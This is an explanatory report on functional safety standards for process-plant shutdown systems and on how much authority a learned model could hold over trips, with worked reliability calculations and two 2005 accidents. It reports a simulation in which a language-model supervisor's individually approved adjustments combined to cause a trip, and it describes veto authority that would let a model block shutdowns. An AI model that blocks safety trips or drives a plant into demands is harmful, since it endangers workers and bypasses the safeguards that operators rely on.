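# Giving learned models authority over safety shutdowns in process plants

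## What is a safety instrumented shutdown, and what authority could a learned model have over it?

Refineries, chemical works and gas plants hold flammable and toxic materials under pressure, often at high temperature. An ordinary control system keeps such a plant within its normal range nearly all the time. When a disturbance exceeds what that system can correct, a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) automatically stops all or part of the process. Engineers call this a trip. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on the protective system working correctly when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the process industry's main standard on the subject, IEC 61511, whose first part is *Functional safety* (2016).

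Most trips follow a simple rule, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit. A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from written rules. Process plants are quickly adopting artificial intelligence for predictive maintenance, anomaly detection and operator support, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety* (2026), from the industry newsletter The Process Safety Report. Letting a learned model order, delay or block a trip would be a much larger step, and how much larger depends on how the trip works and what surrounds it.

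### One trip, from sensor to valve

For example, a reactor might receive its feed through a pipe with a shutdown valve. The reactor normally runs at about 2,700 kPa, and the valve closes if the pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa. (Both pressures come from the simulated plant in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), an experiment described below. The example's other figures are illustrative.) "Close the feed valve on high pressure" is a safety instrumented function (SIF), meaning one protective action against one hazard. A safety instrumented system (SIS) usually carries out many SIFs.

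*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how a trip of this kind works. A pressure transmitter that belongs to the safety system sends its reading to the logic solver, a programmable safety controller. If the reading exceeds the "high-high" set point, 3,000 kPa here, the logic solver switches off its output to a solenoid valve, a small electrical valve on the air supply of the larger shutdown valve. A lower "high" set point only raises an alarm. When the solenoid valve loses its signal, it releases the air that held the shutdown valve open, and a spring pushes the shutdown valve closed. The shutdown valve and its solenoid valve are together called the "final element".

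The plant is then in its safe state, the condition in which the risk of harm is low enough. The running example assumes that stopping the reactor's feed achieves this. But Lundteigen mentions chemical processes that must run until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway. The UK's Health and Safety Executive says in *Control systems*, its guidance for sites with major hazards, that reactions that give off heat may need cooling, stirring or an injected inhibitor throughout, and that losing any one of these can be dangerous.

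In this design, which engineers call de-energise-to-trip, the trip happens when a signal disappears. A cut cable, a power failure or a loss of instrument air closes the valve, just as a real high-pressure signal would. The drawback is some spurious trips, which stop the plant when there is no real hazard. Lundteigen describes them as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production.

An operator normally has to reset the safety function before the plant can leave the safe state. HSE's guidance is that trips should not reset themselves unless the plant can justify it, so the valve stays shut even after the pressure has fallen back to 2,700 kPa. Requiring a manual reset prevents the plant from cycling in and out of danger while nobody looks for the cause. It also means that software able to reset a trip would have much of the power of software able to block one.

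Real trips are often about this simple. AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, has published an account of a CITGO hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A small valve opens to release pressure when the reactor temperature reaches 800°F. A larger one opens at 825°F, or when the recycle compressor stops.

### The layers around the trip

A trip is one of several layers of protection. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, an article by an engineer at the contractor Fluor, states the principle: each layer should act only if the one before it has failed to hold the process. On the reactor, the order is:

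1. Process design: a vessel strong enough, and an inventory small enough, that many upsets never become dangerous.
2. The basic process control system (BPCS), which adjusts feed and cooling to hold 2,700 kPa.
3. An alarm at 2,850 kPa, with time for the operator to cut the feed by hand.
4. The SIS, which closes the feed valve at 3,000 kPa.
5. A relief valve or bursting disc, which opens mechanically at a still higher pressure and lets gas out to the flare.
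6. Emergency response: gas detection, site-wide shutdown, firefighting and evacuation, once something has leaked.

HSE's guidance gives rough figures for two of these layers. No one may claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system, or about one every eleven years. An operator responding to an alarm fails about one time in ten in a well-designed system, and one time in a hundred at best. Lundteigen does not count the two layers as fully independent, because operators generally learn about an upset from the control system and respond through it. The fault that drives the pressure up can also take out the alarm, so the two figures can't simply be multiplied to conclude that a control failure gets past the operator only once in a century or so.

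Norwegian rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment, usually an instrumented trip and a relief valve. Where engineers cannot install a relief valve, they must use a second safety instrumented system (SIS) instead, which leaves no purely mechanical device to keep a vessel from bursting if the trip fails.

### Why the trip is separate and simple

The SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves because control system failure is one of the events it must protect against. Suppose one pressure transmitter served both systems and stuck at 2,600 kPa. The controller would open the feed further to raise the pressure, and the trip logic would detect no problem. This is a common cause failure, a single event that disables several supposedly independent devices. Gould's rule is that the SIS and the BPCS share no sensing, logic or final elements. IEC includes the separation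 in its definition of a BPCS as a system that performs no SIF.

Practice is somewhat looser between two safety systems. Lundteigen describes Norwegian installations where the process shutdown system and the emergency shutdown system close the same valve. Each system has its own solenoid valve, and the emergency system must still be able to close the shared valve when the process shutdown system's solenoid valve has failed.

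The main argument for simple logic is that engineers can know in advance what the system will do. An engineer can state the output of a threshold for every possible reading. A technician can test it by isolating the transmitter from the process, pumping its tubing up to the set point and watching whether the logic solver responds. HSE accordingly prefers simple technical solutions to complex ones in its guidance. Even ordinary programmable controllers once had to be justified. Margetts (1987), writing about a batch reactor with an instrumented trip and a bursting disc, held that a programmable system in a high-risk application must be at least as safe as a non-programmable one, and that hard-wired logic might sometimes be the answer. Programming is still restricted. Fernández, De Assis and colleagues at the physics laboratory CERN, in *Towards the Optimization of the Safety Life-Cycle for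 Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe safety programs that engineers must write in one of two graphical languages, using limited data types and operations.

Any complexity usually comes from voting. The reactor might have three pressure transmitters and trip when at least two of them read above 3,000 kPa, which is written 2oo3 ("two out of three"). If one transmitter sticks low, the other two can still trip the plant, and one that sticks high can't trip it alone. An MooN arrangement can still trip with up to N − M channels dead. One-out-of-two voting is therefore good at catching real hazards but prone to spurious trips, while two-out-of-two voting has fewer spurious trips but is more likely to miss a real hazard.

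### Safety integrity levels

Some hazards need more dependable protection than others, and the standards grade the requirement in four safety integrity levels (SILs). A demand is an occasion on which the process reaches a state that requires the SIF to act. For functions that face no more than one demand a year, which covers most trips in process plants, the grade depends on PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails to act when a demand comes. The risk reduction factor is its inverse, 1/PFDavg. Fernández and colleagues reproduce the bands from IEC 61511:

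| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

If a control fault pushes the reactor towards 3,000 kPa once every eleven years, and the calculation doesn't count on the operator to intervene, a SIL 2 function with a PFDavg of 0.005 would fail to stop the pressure about once in 2,200 years. Lundteigen notes that process plants mostly need SIL 1 and SIL 2, and more rarely SIL 3, because they spread protection over several layers.

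The figure applies to the whole chain from transmitter to valve, and HSE notes that the actuators are often the least reliable part. A learned model might improve the decision to trip, but it cannot free a seized valve. The discussion of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 that follows covers how engineers calculate PFDavg and what else a plant must do to claim a level.

### Six degrees of authority

A model has the least authority when it only *advises an operator*. On the reactor, it might display a warning at 2,760 kPa that the cooling is failing, and the operator would decide whether to cut the feed. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) presents learned logical rules for classifying failures in ethylene oxidation and sketches an advisory system that would use them to help operators identify what had gone wrong. Advice still affects the plant through the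 operator's actions, so Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) count advisory systems as "safety-related" in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the assurance company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator.

A model has more power when it *runs the process above an untouched SIS*. As a supervisor of the BPCS, it can change the reactor's pressure set point or production rate, but it cannot change the trip at 3,000 kPa. Alhazmi tested this arrangement with language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The models could adjust set points, switch on prepared control loops, run approved procedures or order an orderly shutdown, but they could not write to valves. Of 156 simulated 48-hour runs, three ended in a trip. One of the three began with a disturbance that the basic controllers would have handled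 without a trip on their own. The model made five adjustments, each of which had passed an automatic check. Together they drained a downstream vessel to its low-level limit, and the interlock tripped as designed in response to a demand the model had created.

Something similar has happened in a real plant with a more conventional algorithm. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes an air separation plant under model predictive control, which computes its moves from a mathematical model of the process. The controller received incorrect feedback, made the wrong moves and caused a serious nitrogen blockage. The operator switched the controller off and took over, but responded slowly, which made the accident worse.

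The rules for developing and verifying control software are fairly relaxed because a separate SIS backs up the control system, and Markussen and colleagues conclude that artificial intelligence may enter control functions more easily than safety functions. HSE is more cautious. In guidance written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, it treats a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and in need of its own risk assessment.

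*Trip-only authority* gives a model its own way to close the feed valve but no way to keep it open. The model might trip the reactor at 2,800 kPa because temperature, coolant flow and stirring torque together point to a runaway. The three transmitters and their 3,000 kPa limit work as before. Markussen and colleagues can imagine something similar in the longer term, where a model could also automatically activate safety functions that only a person can activate today.

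A model could also *adjust the trip limits*, for example by moving the set point between 2,900 and 3,200 kPa to suit the grade of product. Raising the set point leaves the SIF less time to act. Process safety time is the interval between the original failure and the accident that follows if the SIF does nothing. The available SIF response time is the part of that interval left once the pressure reaches the set point, according to the definitions in the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, the trade magazine that carried Gould's article. Suppose the pressure climbs from 2,700 kPa at 10 kPa per second and the vessel's design limit is 3,300 kPa. A trip at 3,000 kPa leaves 30 seconds to close the valve, while a trip at 3,200 kPa leaves 10. If the valve needs 15 seconds, the trip at 3,200 kPa comes too late even though every component has worked.

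With *veto authority*, a model can delay, block or bypass a trip that the conventional logic has called for. For example, the transmitters read 3,010 kPa, the model classifies the reading as a passing spike, and the valve stays open. Plants would call this a bypass, which IEC defines as an action or facility that prevents all or part of the SIS from doing its job. IEC's examples include holding the output to the final element in its normal state. People use bypasses for testing and maintenance. HSE expects every override to be authorised, secured, recorded, monitored and reviewed, and Lundteigen adds limits on the outage time and compensating measures during the outage. A model with a veto would apply a bypass within seconds during a possible emergency, without these controls unless the designers built them in.

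Conventional engineering sometimes delays a trip deliberately. In Gould's example, described in PTQ, a timer starts when a steam system at a British refinery reaches a lower temperature limit of 280°C, giving the control system a chance to recover. If the temperature has not dropped back when the timer runs out, the system shuts down. A second, higher limit covers more severe failures. This delay differs from a model's veto because engineers fixed its length in advance, after simulating the failures, and counted it as part of the process safety time. A model with a veto would set the length of the delay during the event itself.

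In the last degree, a learned model *replaces the trip logic*. It takes the three pressure readings and perhaps fifty others, and its output alone holds the feed valve open or lets it close. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI inside a SIF only "in rare cases", and they show the trained function surrounded by voting, limiting logic and a simpler backup. Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI in safety functions in the near future, because the burden of proof would be considerable.

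### Adding a trip and blocking a trip

These degrees look like a ladder, but the important division runs between permission to add a trip and permission to block one. Let C be true when the conventional 2oo3 logic calls for a trip, M true when the model calls for one, and V true when the model blocks one. The valve closes when T is true:

- with trip-only authority, T = C or M;
- with veto authority, T = C and not V.

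Under trip-only authority, the valve closes whenever it would have closed without the model, and sometimes when it would not have. This holds however bad the model is, provided that its connection cannot disturb the conventional path. A worthless model stops production unnecessarily, but it does not make the reactor's high-pressure trip any less likely to work. Under veto authority, the model causes no extra closures, but it sometimes keeps the valve open when it would otherwise have closed. Every veto on a real demand is a missed trip. If the model blocked one real demand in a hundred, that alone would push the function out of the SIL 2 band.

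A model's authority over a shutdown depends on how it is wired into the trip logic, whatever the designers call it. A model that can lower the trip limit to 2,900 kPa can add trips, and one that can raise it to 3,200 kPa can block some. If the valve closes only when the pressure crosses the limit and the model also votes to trip, the model has a veto. Replacing one of the three transmitters with the model gives it a partial veto, because if it fails to vote for a trip, both remaining transmitters must work, so the system can no longer tolerate a fault in either. A model that replaces the logic altogether can both add trips and block them.

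Trip-only authority can still be dangerous. Lundteigen points out that moving to a safe state can itself create a hazard, and Alhazmi notes that emergency shutdowns expose units to transient risk. If a half-finished reaction may run away, a needless trip could start an accident. The argument for trip-only authority is strong when the reactor is safe once the feed stops. Otherwise, the hazard analysis has to cover the model's false alarms as well as its missed hazards.

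Two of the benefits that proponents hope for can come from a model that only advises or adds trips. The first is earlier detection, since a threshold set at 3,000 kPa doesn't respond to a problem until the pressure reaches that level. The second is catching hazards that no single sensor shows, such as a slow build-up of one reactant. There is some evidence that models can help with this. In Alhazmi's simulation, the main language model ended with the right diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 of 39 for a table of alarm rules. However, the model could consult a perfect forward simulation of the plant, and full conventional control avoided every trip without any diagnosis.

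Proponents also hope for fewer spurious trips. Gould stresses how disruptive these are in plants that take a long time to shut down and start up. Better control can help by keeping the process further from its limits, and better sensors can help by reducing false readings. But once the conventional logic has signalled a trip, a model can prevent it only by keeping the valve open, which requires a veto.

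## How do IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 make an automatic trip trustworthy?

A reactor's high-pressure trip may go unused for ten years and then have to work on the first attempt. Those idle years provide very little evidence of whether it will. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 therefore rely on a calculation of how often the parts fail and on documented procedures that keep mistakes out of the design.

### Who follows which standard

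IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Manufacturers of devices for use in a SIS, such as pressure transmitters and safety controllers, follow IEC 61508. The contractor that assembles these devices into a trip and the company that runs the plant follow IEC 61511.

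For software, which standard applies depends on the programming language. IEC distinguishes three kinds. A fixed program language lets the user set only parameters, such as the measuring range of a transmitter. A limited variability language offers a restricted set of building blocks for plant logic. A full variability language is a general-purpose one such as C. Plant engineers can work in the first two under IEC 61511, but anyone who writes embedded software or uses a full variability language must follow the software part of IEC 61508. A learned model would almost certainly come under IEC 61508, because developers write neural networks in general-purpose languages.

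The current edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. The set of the series that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains that edition. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 applies until a third edition replaces it. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026), and the 61508 Association, an industry group of manufacturers, plant operators and certifiers, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

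### From a hazard to a required SIL

IEC 61511 organizes the work as a safety life cycle that runs from the first hazard analysis until the plant scraps the equipment. The plant has to determine the SIL for each hazard, because the standard does not set it.

The life cycle starts with a team listing what can go wrong on the reactor, such as a loss of cooling or a control fault that increases the feed, and the consequences. Since 2016 the team has also had to assess security risks. Fernández and colleagues describe a small case from CERN, where a water leak could overheat a water-cooled cable, melt its insulation and cause a short circuit. They graded the risk with a risk graph, a chart that combines the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid it and how likely it is. The risk to people required SIL 1 because someone could die, but staff spend less than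 a tenth of their working time there. The risk to the equipment, which is always there, required SIL 2 because the damage would delay testing by several weeks. The engineers found it hard to agree on a scale for equipment losses, a choice they say had a very large effect on everything after it.

Process plants more often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives its basic formula. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each protective layer fails:

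accident frequency = initiating frequency × p₁ × p₂ × …

The analyst then compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. The gap is the PFDavg that the new safety function must achieve. On the reactor, with an illustrative relief valve and an illustrative tolerable frequency, the sum looks like this:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| A control fault drives the pressure up | 0.088 per year (once in eleven years) |
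| The relief valve fails to open | 0.01 |
| Vessel ruptures without a trip | 0.00088 per year |
| Tolerable frequency of rupture | 0.000005 per year |
| PFDavg required of the trip | 0.0057 |

The trip therefore has to be SIL 2, with a risk reduction factor of about 175.

If the operator's response to the alarm were also counted, at one failure in ten, the required PFDavg would rise to 0.057, and a SIL 1 trip would be enough. But Jahanian stresses that multiplying these figures is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. If one fault both raises the pressure and disables the alarm, the SIL 1 trip's PFDavg is about ten times too high. Where such dependencies matter, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which traces how shared causes combine to produce an accident.

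### Independence from the control system

IEC calls two failures dependent when the chance of both happening is greater than the product of their separate chances. Its examples of shared causes include heat, humidity, overvoltage, fire, corrosion, bugs, installation errors and misuse.

The BPCS is separate from the SIS, but it can also count as a protective layer. For example, a second control loop might cut the reactor's feed at 2,900 kPa. IEC 61511 limits the credit for such a layer to a risk reduction factor of 10, and a plant cannot claim credit for the loop whose failure started the upset. SIL 1 begins at that limit, so a plant that claimed more would be treating part of the BPCS as a SIF.

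Suppose a learned model that supervises the control system caught 99 dangerous upsets out of 100. The plant could still claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for it, unless the plant developed and assessed it as a safety function. If the model reads the same transmitters as the control loop, the plant might not be able to claim any risk reduction, because one stuck transmitter would give both the same wrong reading.

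### Specification, design and validation

The next step is to write the safety requirements specification, the document against which people will check everything else. For the reactor, it would state that the feed valve closes within 15 seconds when two of three transmitters read above 3,000 kPa, and that the function is SIL 2. It would also state what happens when a transmitter reports a fault and how an operator resets the trip. CERN's engineers often write the logic as a cause-and-effect matrix, a grid that links each dangerous condition to the action it must trigger. IEC 61511-2, the standard's volume of guidance, includes a worked example of these stages for a reactor, from hazard analysis to a finished program.

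Fernández and colleagues divide the design work for each safety instrumented function (SIF) into four analyses: random hardware failures, the amount of redundancy, the choice of devices with few built-in faults, and the application program. The supplier usually runs a factory acceptance test before shipping the logic solver. After installation, staff validate the trip against its specification by applying pressure to the real transmitters and timing the real valve.

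### Random hardware failures

If a transmitter's signal dies, the logic solver's diagnostics detect it and a technician can fix it within hours. A transmitter frozen at 2,700 kPa is much worse, because its reading is correct for as long as the reactor stays at 2,700 kPa. This is a dangerous undetected failure, and it stays hidden until a real demand on the trip or the next proof test, a periodic check meant to find such faults.

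Suppose these failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour and technicians test the device every τ hours. The probability that it has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is half of that:

PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

With a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), PFDavg is about 0.009, which means the transmitter is useless for an average of 77 hours a year without anyone knowing. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses the same rate and interval to show that a single device would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, and that a site with 25 of them would find a failure roughly every second year.

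Redundancy lowers the average probability of failure on demand. A 1oo2 pair fails to trip only when both devices have failed, so its average is that of (λt)² over the test interval τ, which is (λτ)²/3. A 2oo3 group fails to trip when any two of its three devices have failed. There are three such pairs, so its average is three times as high, or (λτ)².

Both results assume that the devices fail independently. In practice a technician may miscalibrate all three transmitters on the same morning, or the same sludge may block all three pressure connections. The usual correction assigns a fraction β of the failures to common causes. These disable every channel at once, so they behave like the failures of a single device:

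- 1oo2: PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2
- 2oo3: PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ / 2

If β is 5%, the reactor's 2oo3 transmitters have a PFDavg of about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and a 1oo2 pair would have about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Common-cause failures contribute more than half of the first figure and over four-fifths of the second. The three transmitters are about 12 times less likely than a single one to fail on demand, and would be about 28 times less likely if there were no common-cause failures.

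Sources differ on the common cause term. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) follows a table in IEC 61508-6 and multiplies β by 1.5 for 2oo3 voting, which would raise the reactor's figure to about 9 × 10⁻⁴. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) doubles the term, which would give about 1.2 × 10⁻³. The inputs are uncertain too. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, collects failure rates from field experience, and *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses operating experience to set values of β. It seems sensible to treat a calculated PFDavg as accurate only to within a factor of about two.

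### The whole chain, and imperfect tests

The PFDavg of a trip is roughly the sum of the PFDavg values of its sensors, logic solver and final elements. The 61508 Association works through a high-pressure trip much like the reactor's, but with two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. The second column below adds the larger common cause factor and allows for proof tests that miss some faults.

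| Part | Basic calculation | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Three pressure transmitters, 2oo3 | 0.00024 | 0.00068 |
| Logic solver | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Two shutdown valves, 1oo2 | 0.00105 | 0.00271 |
| Whole function | 0.00129 | 0.00339 |
| Risk reduction factor | 777 | 295 |

The trip stays within SIL 2 but gives well under half the protection first calculated. Nearly all the loss comes from the imperfect tests, since the common cause correction alone lowers the risk reduction factor only to 717.

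When technicians test a valve, they can stroke, time and inspect it to find out whether it sticks or moves slowly. In the Association's example they do not test for internal leakage, which accounts for 15% of the failures in its data, so the test covers only 85%. A leaking valve can pass every year until someone overhauls or replaces it. If the yearly test of the single transmitter described above found only 90% of hidden faults, and the plant replaced the transmitter after ten years, its PFDavg would rise from 0.009 to about 0.017, which is too high for SIL 2.

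The logic solver contributes less than 0.2% of the total PFDavg. The calculation can't by itself justify using a learned model, because it counts hardware failures but not wrong decisions by working hardware. If engineers replaced the pressure threshold with a model running on equally reliable electronics, the calculated PFDavg would hardly change, even if the model were worthless.

A low PFDavg is also not enough, because failure data can understate how often devices fail. IEC 61511 therefore sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults a subsystem must tolerate and still act. An MooN arrangement has a fault tolerance of N − M. The minimum is 0 for SIL 1 and for SIL 2 functions that face rare demands, 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4. The reactor can have a single shutdown valve at SIL 2, but at SIL 3 it would need two, however reliable the manufacturer says the valve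 is.

IEC 61508 offers another route, which Fernández and colleagues also describe. It depends on the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are harmless or caught by diagnostics. The valve assembly in the Association's example has a fraction of about 67%. For simple devices, that would support SIL 2 with one valve and SIL 3 with two. Limits are stricter for devices that contain a processor.

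### Systematic failures

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or maintenance. If an engineer enters the reactor's limit as 3,300 kPa instead of 3,000, all three channels will trip too late on every demand. Voting doesn't help, because all three channels use the same wrong limit. Nothing wears out, so there is also no failure rate to put into a formula.

The standards deal with such mistakes mainly by controlling how people work. IEC 61508 grades the result as systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. A controller with SC 2 is suitable for functions up to SIL 2, as long as the user follows its safety manual. People often confuse the two scales, and the third edition of IEC 61508 clarifies that the SIL is what the function requires, while the systematic capability is what the device or software has achieved.

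To reach a given SIL, developers choose techniques from tables that cover each stage of software development. The tables rate each technique for each SIL, from "not recommended" to "highly recommended". A team that skips a highly recommended technique has to justify what it did instead. The draft third edition that IEC circulated in 2025 also has an annex that relates the techniques to the properties developers want from the software, so that a team can argue from a technique's purpose and not just show that it was used.

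Restricted languages are part of the same effort and make some unusually strong checks possible. Engineers at CERN use a program called PLCverif for model checking, which compares the safety program with its specification for every possible combination of inputs. This is very easy for the reactor's vote because each of the three transmitters is either above or below the limit, which gives only eight combinations. The valve should close in four of them.

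Traceability means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Maintaining these links is tedious. Fernández and colleagues report that their functional safety expert still did it by hand, and that a typical mistake is to change a SIF in the specification but forget to update its proof test. The third edition of IEC 61508 collects the traceability requirements for software in a single table and adds requirements for regression testing, where developers repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether it broke anything.

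A plant can also justify a device by prior use, with enough evidence from service to show that dangerous systematic faults are rare enough for the required SIL. This route covers devices with fixed programs and those programmed in limited variability languages. Software in a full variability language has to meet IEC 61508. The evidence applies only to a particular version in similar service, so if developers retrained a model every few months, the earlier evidence would stop applying each time.

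The weak point is the assumption in the standards that a team using the SIL 2 techniques has made systematic failures rare enough to meet the numerical target for a SIL 2 function. For simple logic, this is a reasonable engineering judgement backed by decades of practice. However, the PFDavg of 0.005 on the reactor's data sheet doesn't test that judgement, because it covers only random failures.

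### Bypass, modification and independent assessment

People can undo a good design after the plant starts up by bypassing parts of it. IEC's list of bypasses includes holding the valve's output in its normal state, blocking a transmitter's input while its reading stays on the operator's screen, forcing a value in the program with an engineering tool, and opening a pipe around the shutdown valve. During a bypass, the plant may keep running only with compensating measures, which IEC defines as planned and documented ways of managing the risk while the SIS is degraded. On the reactor, the plant could post someone at a separate pressure gauge with authority to close the feed by hand.

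Time limits on bypasses matter because even a short bypass can raise PFDavg significantly. A trip with a PFDavg of 0.005 is unavailable for the equivalent of 44 hours a year. If the plant ran for another 44 hours that year with the trip bypassed, PFDavg would double and the function would fall out of SIL 2. Lundteigen and Rausand compare two ways to carry out a month-long repair on a 1oo2 subsystem. Taking both channels out of service adds about 0.0015 to PFDavg, compared with about 0.00004 if the healthy channel stays in service.

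Engineers must take modifications back through the life cycle. If the plant wants to raise the trip limit from 3,000 to 3,050 kPa, they must work out how the change affects safety and return to the earliest stage it affects before anyone touches the logic solver. In this case, that stage is the hazard analysis, because the valve would have less time to close. They then revise the specification, change the program, repeat the relevant tests and update the proof test procedure. Retraining a learned model would be a modification that has to follow the same process, but the engineers would have to work out its effect on safety without being able to point to one changed number.

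Finally, someone outside the project has to review the work. IEC 61511 calls this a functional safety assessment and places it at five points: after the specification, after the design, before hazardous material enters the plant, after some operating experience, and after a modification. CERN puts at least one outsider on the assessment team and has another independent person carry out a separate audit. The third edition of IEC 61508 sets more detailed competence requirements for the people involved and introduces requirements for their independence.

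### What a fixed threshold makes easy

These methods do not depend on the trip being a fixed threshold, but they do rely on several things that a threshold provides almost for free:

- The specification can be complete, because one sentence covers every possible set of readings. That doesn't prove that 3,000 kPa is the right limit, or that pressure is the right thing to measure. A hazard analysis can get both wrong.
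- The behaviour is repeatable. The same readings produce the same output every time, so a successful proof test is good evidence about the next real demand, at least until a part fails.
- People can review the logic. An assessor who has never seen the plant can compare the program with the specification in an afternoon and say whether they match.
- Change is under control. The limit that engineers validated is the limit in force ten years later unless someone alters it, and when someone does, an engineer can say in advance which pressures the trip will now treat differently.

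## What do missed trips and false trips cost?

A missed trip occurs when a safety function fails to act on a real demand. Engineers can usually make missed trips rarer only by accepting more false trips or buying more equipment, so the consequences of each error matter. Two accidents in 2005 show what can happen when protection against overfilling fails.

### Texas City, March 2005

Explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board put the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion. Operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out, until the 52-metre tower overflowed into the pipe at its top. Three relief valves opened for six minutes and sent about 196,500 litres towards a vent stack that had no flare.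 Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and ignited, most likely when a diesel truck backfired nearby.

Almost every level instrument that could have warned the operators had failed:

- The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower, and its calibration did not match the density of the hot liquid. Sixteen minutes before the explosion it read 78% and falling, equivalent to 2.4 metres of liquid. The real level was 48 metres.
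- A separate, hard-wired high-level alarm never sounded, probably because worn and misaligned parts had jammed.
- The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years.
- The high-level alarm on the drum below the vent stack had a damaged float. Technicians often tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which hid the damage.

One alarm did work, and it stayed on from 3:09 a.m. until the explosion, but operators routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it.

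The tower at Texas City had no automatic shutdown on high level, so the accident was not strictly a missed trip. The CSB notes that even with working instruments, BP would have relied on operators to stop the filling in time. For towers where overfilling could be severe, its report recommends redundant instruments and a separate SIS. The CSB also blames cost-cutting, fatigue, poor training and weak oversight, problems that a single extra SIF would not have fixed. In 2002 managers had decided not to connect the unit to a new flare, and that decision allowed a smaller pipe and saved $150,000.

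The wish to avoid a shutdown also contributed. In earlier start-ups the level in the tower had tended to drop suddenly. If it dropped too far, the flow to the furnace would stop and the furnace would trip, ending the start-up. Operators therefore kept the level high, even though no trip protected against a high level. A learned model fitted to the unit's history might have learned to do the same, since most of the unit's earlier start-ups had involved high levels in the tower.

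### Buncefield, December 2005

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had an automatic trip to prevent overfilling, but it failed. *Buncefield* (2011) describes the failure. HSE and the Environment Agency produced the report jointly as the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazards.

Tank 912 was filling with petrol overnight when its level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. on 11 December. Its three high-level alarms all took their readings from that gauge, so none could sound. An independent switch, set above the alarms, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. The switch had a test lever that a padlock was meant to hold in its working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the installer, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could sit in a position that disabled the switch.

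Petrol began to overflow at about 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, which the regulators attributed partly to it happening early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

The gauge had given plenty of warning, sticking 14 times since the end of August. In 2004 the depot had used Tank 912 for about three months knowing that the previous switch was broken, and a second busy tank had run without a switch for at least nine months. None of this would appear in a calculated PFDavg, which covers random hardware failures and not a missing padlock. Here too, staff had a reason to keep things running. They gave priority to two pipelines they could not control, because they feared a financial penalty if the site slowed or stopped them.

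The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) estimates the cost of the accident at over £1 billion and calls it the UK's most costly industrial accident. Much of that fell on businesses outside the site, which claimed around £500 million from insurers, according to a report on the official investigation in The MJ, a local government magazine. Five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. That is about 1% of the total loss. The court fined the manufacturer and the installer of the switch £1,000 each.

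In both accidents, other measurements hinted at the problem. At Texas City the control system showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, and even the 4,100 was an error. At Buncefield the level reading stayed flat while fuel kept arriving. Simple subtraction would have caught these mismatches between sensors, which are the kind that proponents hope learned models will catch. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge system could also raise an alarm if the level was unexpectedly static. The depot's supervisors had no display of the flow in those two pipelines, and a model with the same data would also have lacked those readings.

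### What a spurious trip costs

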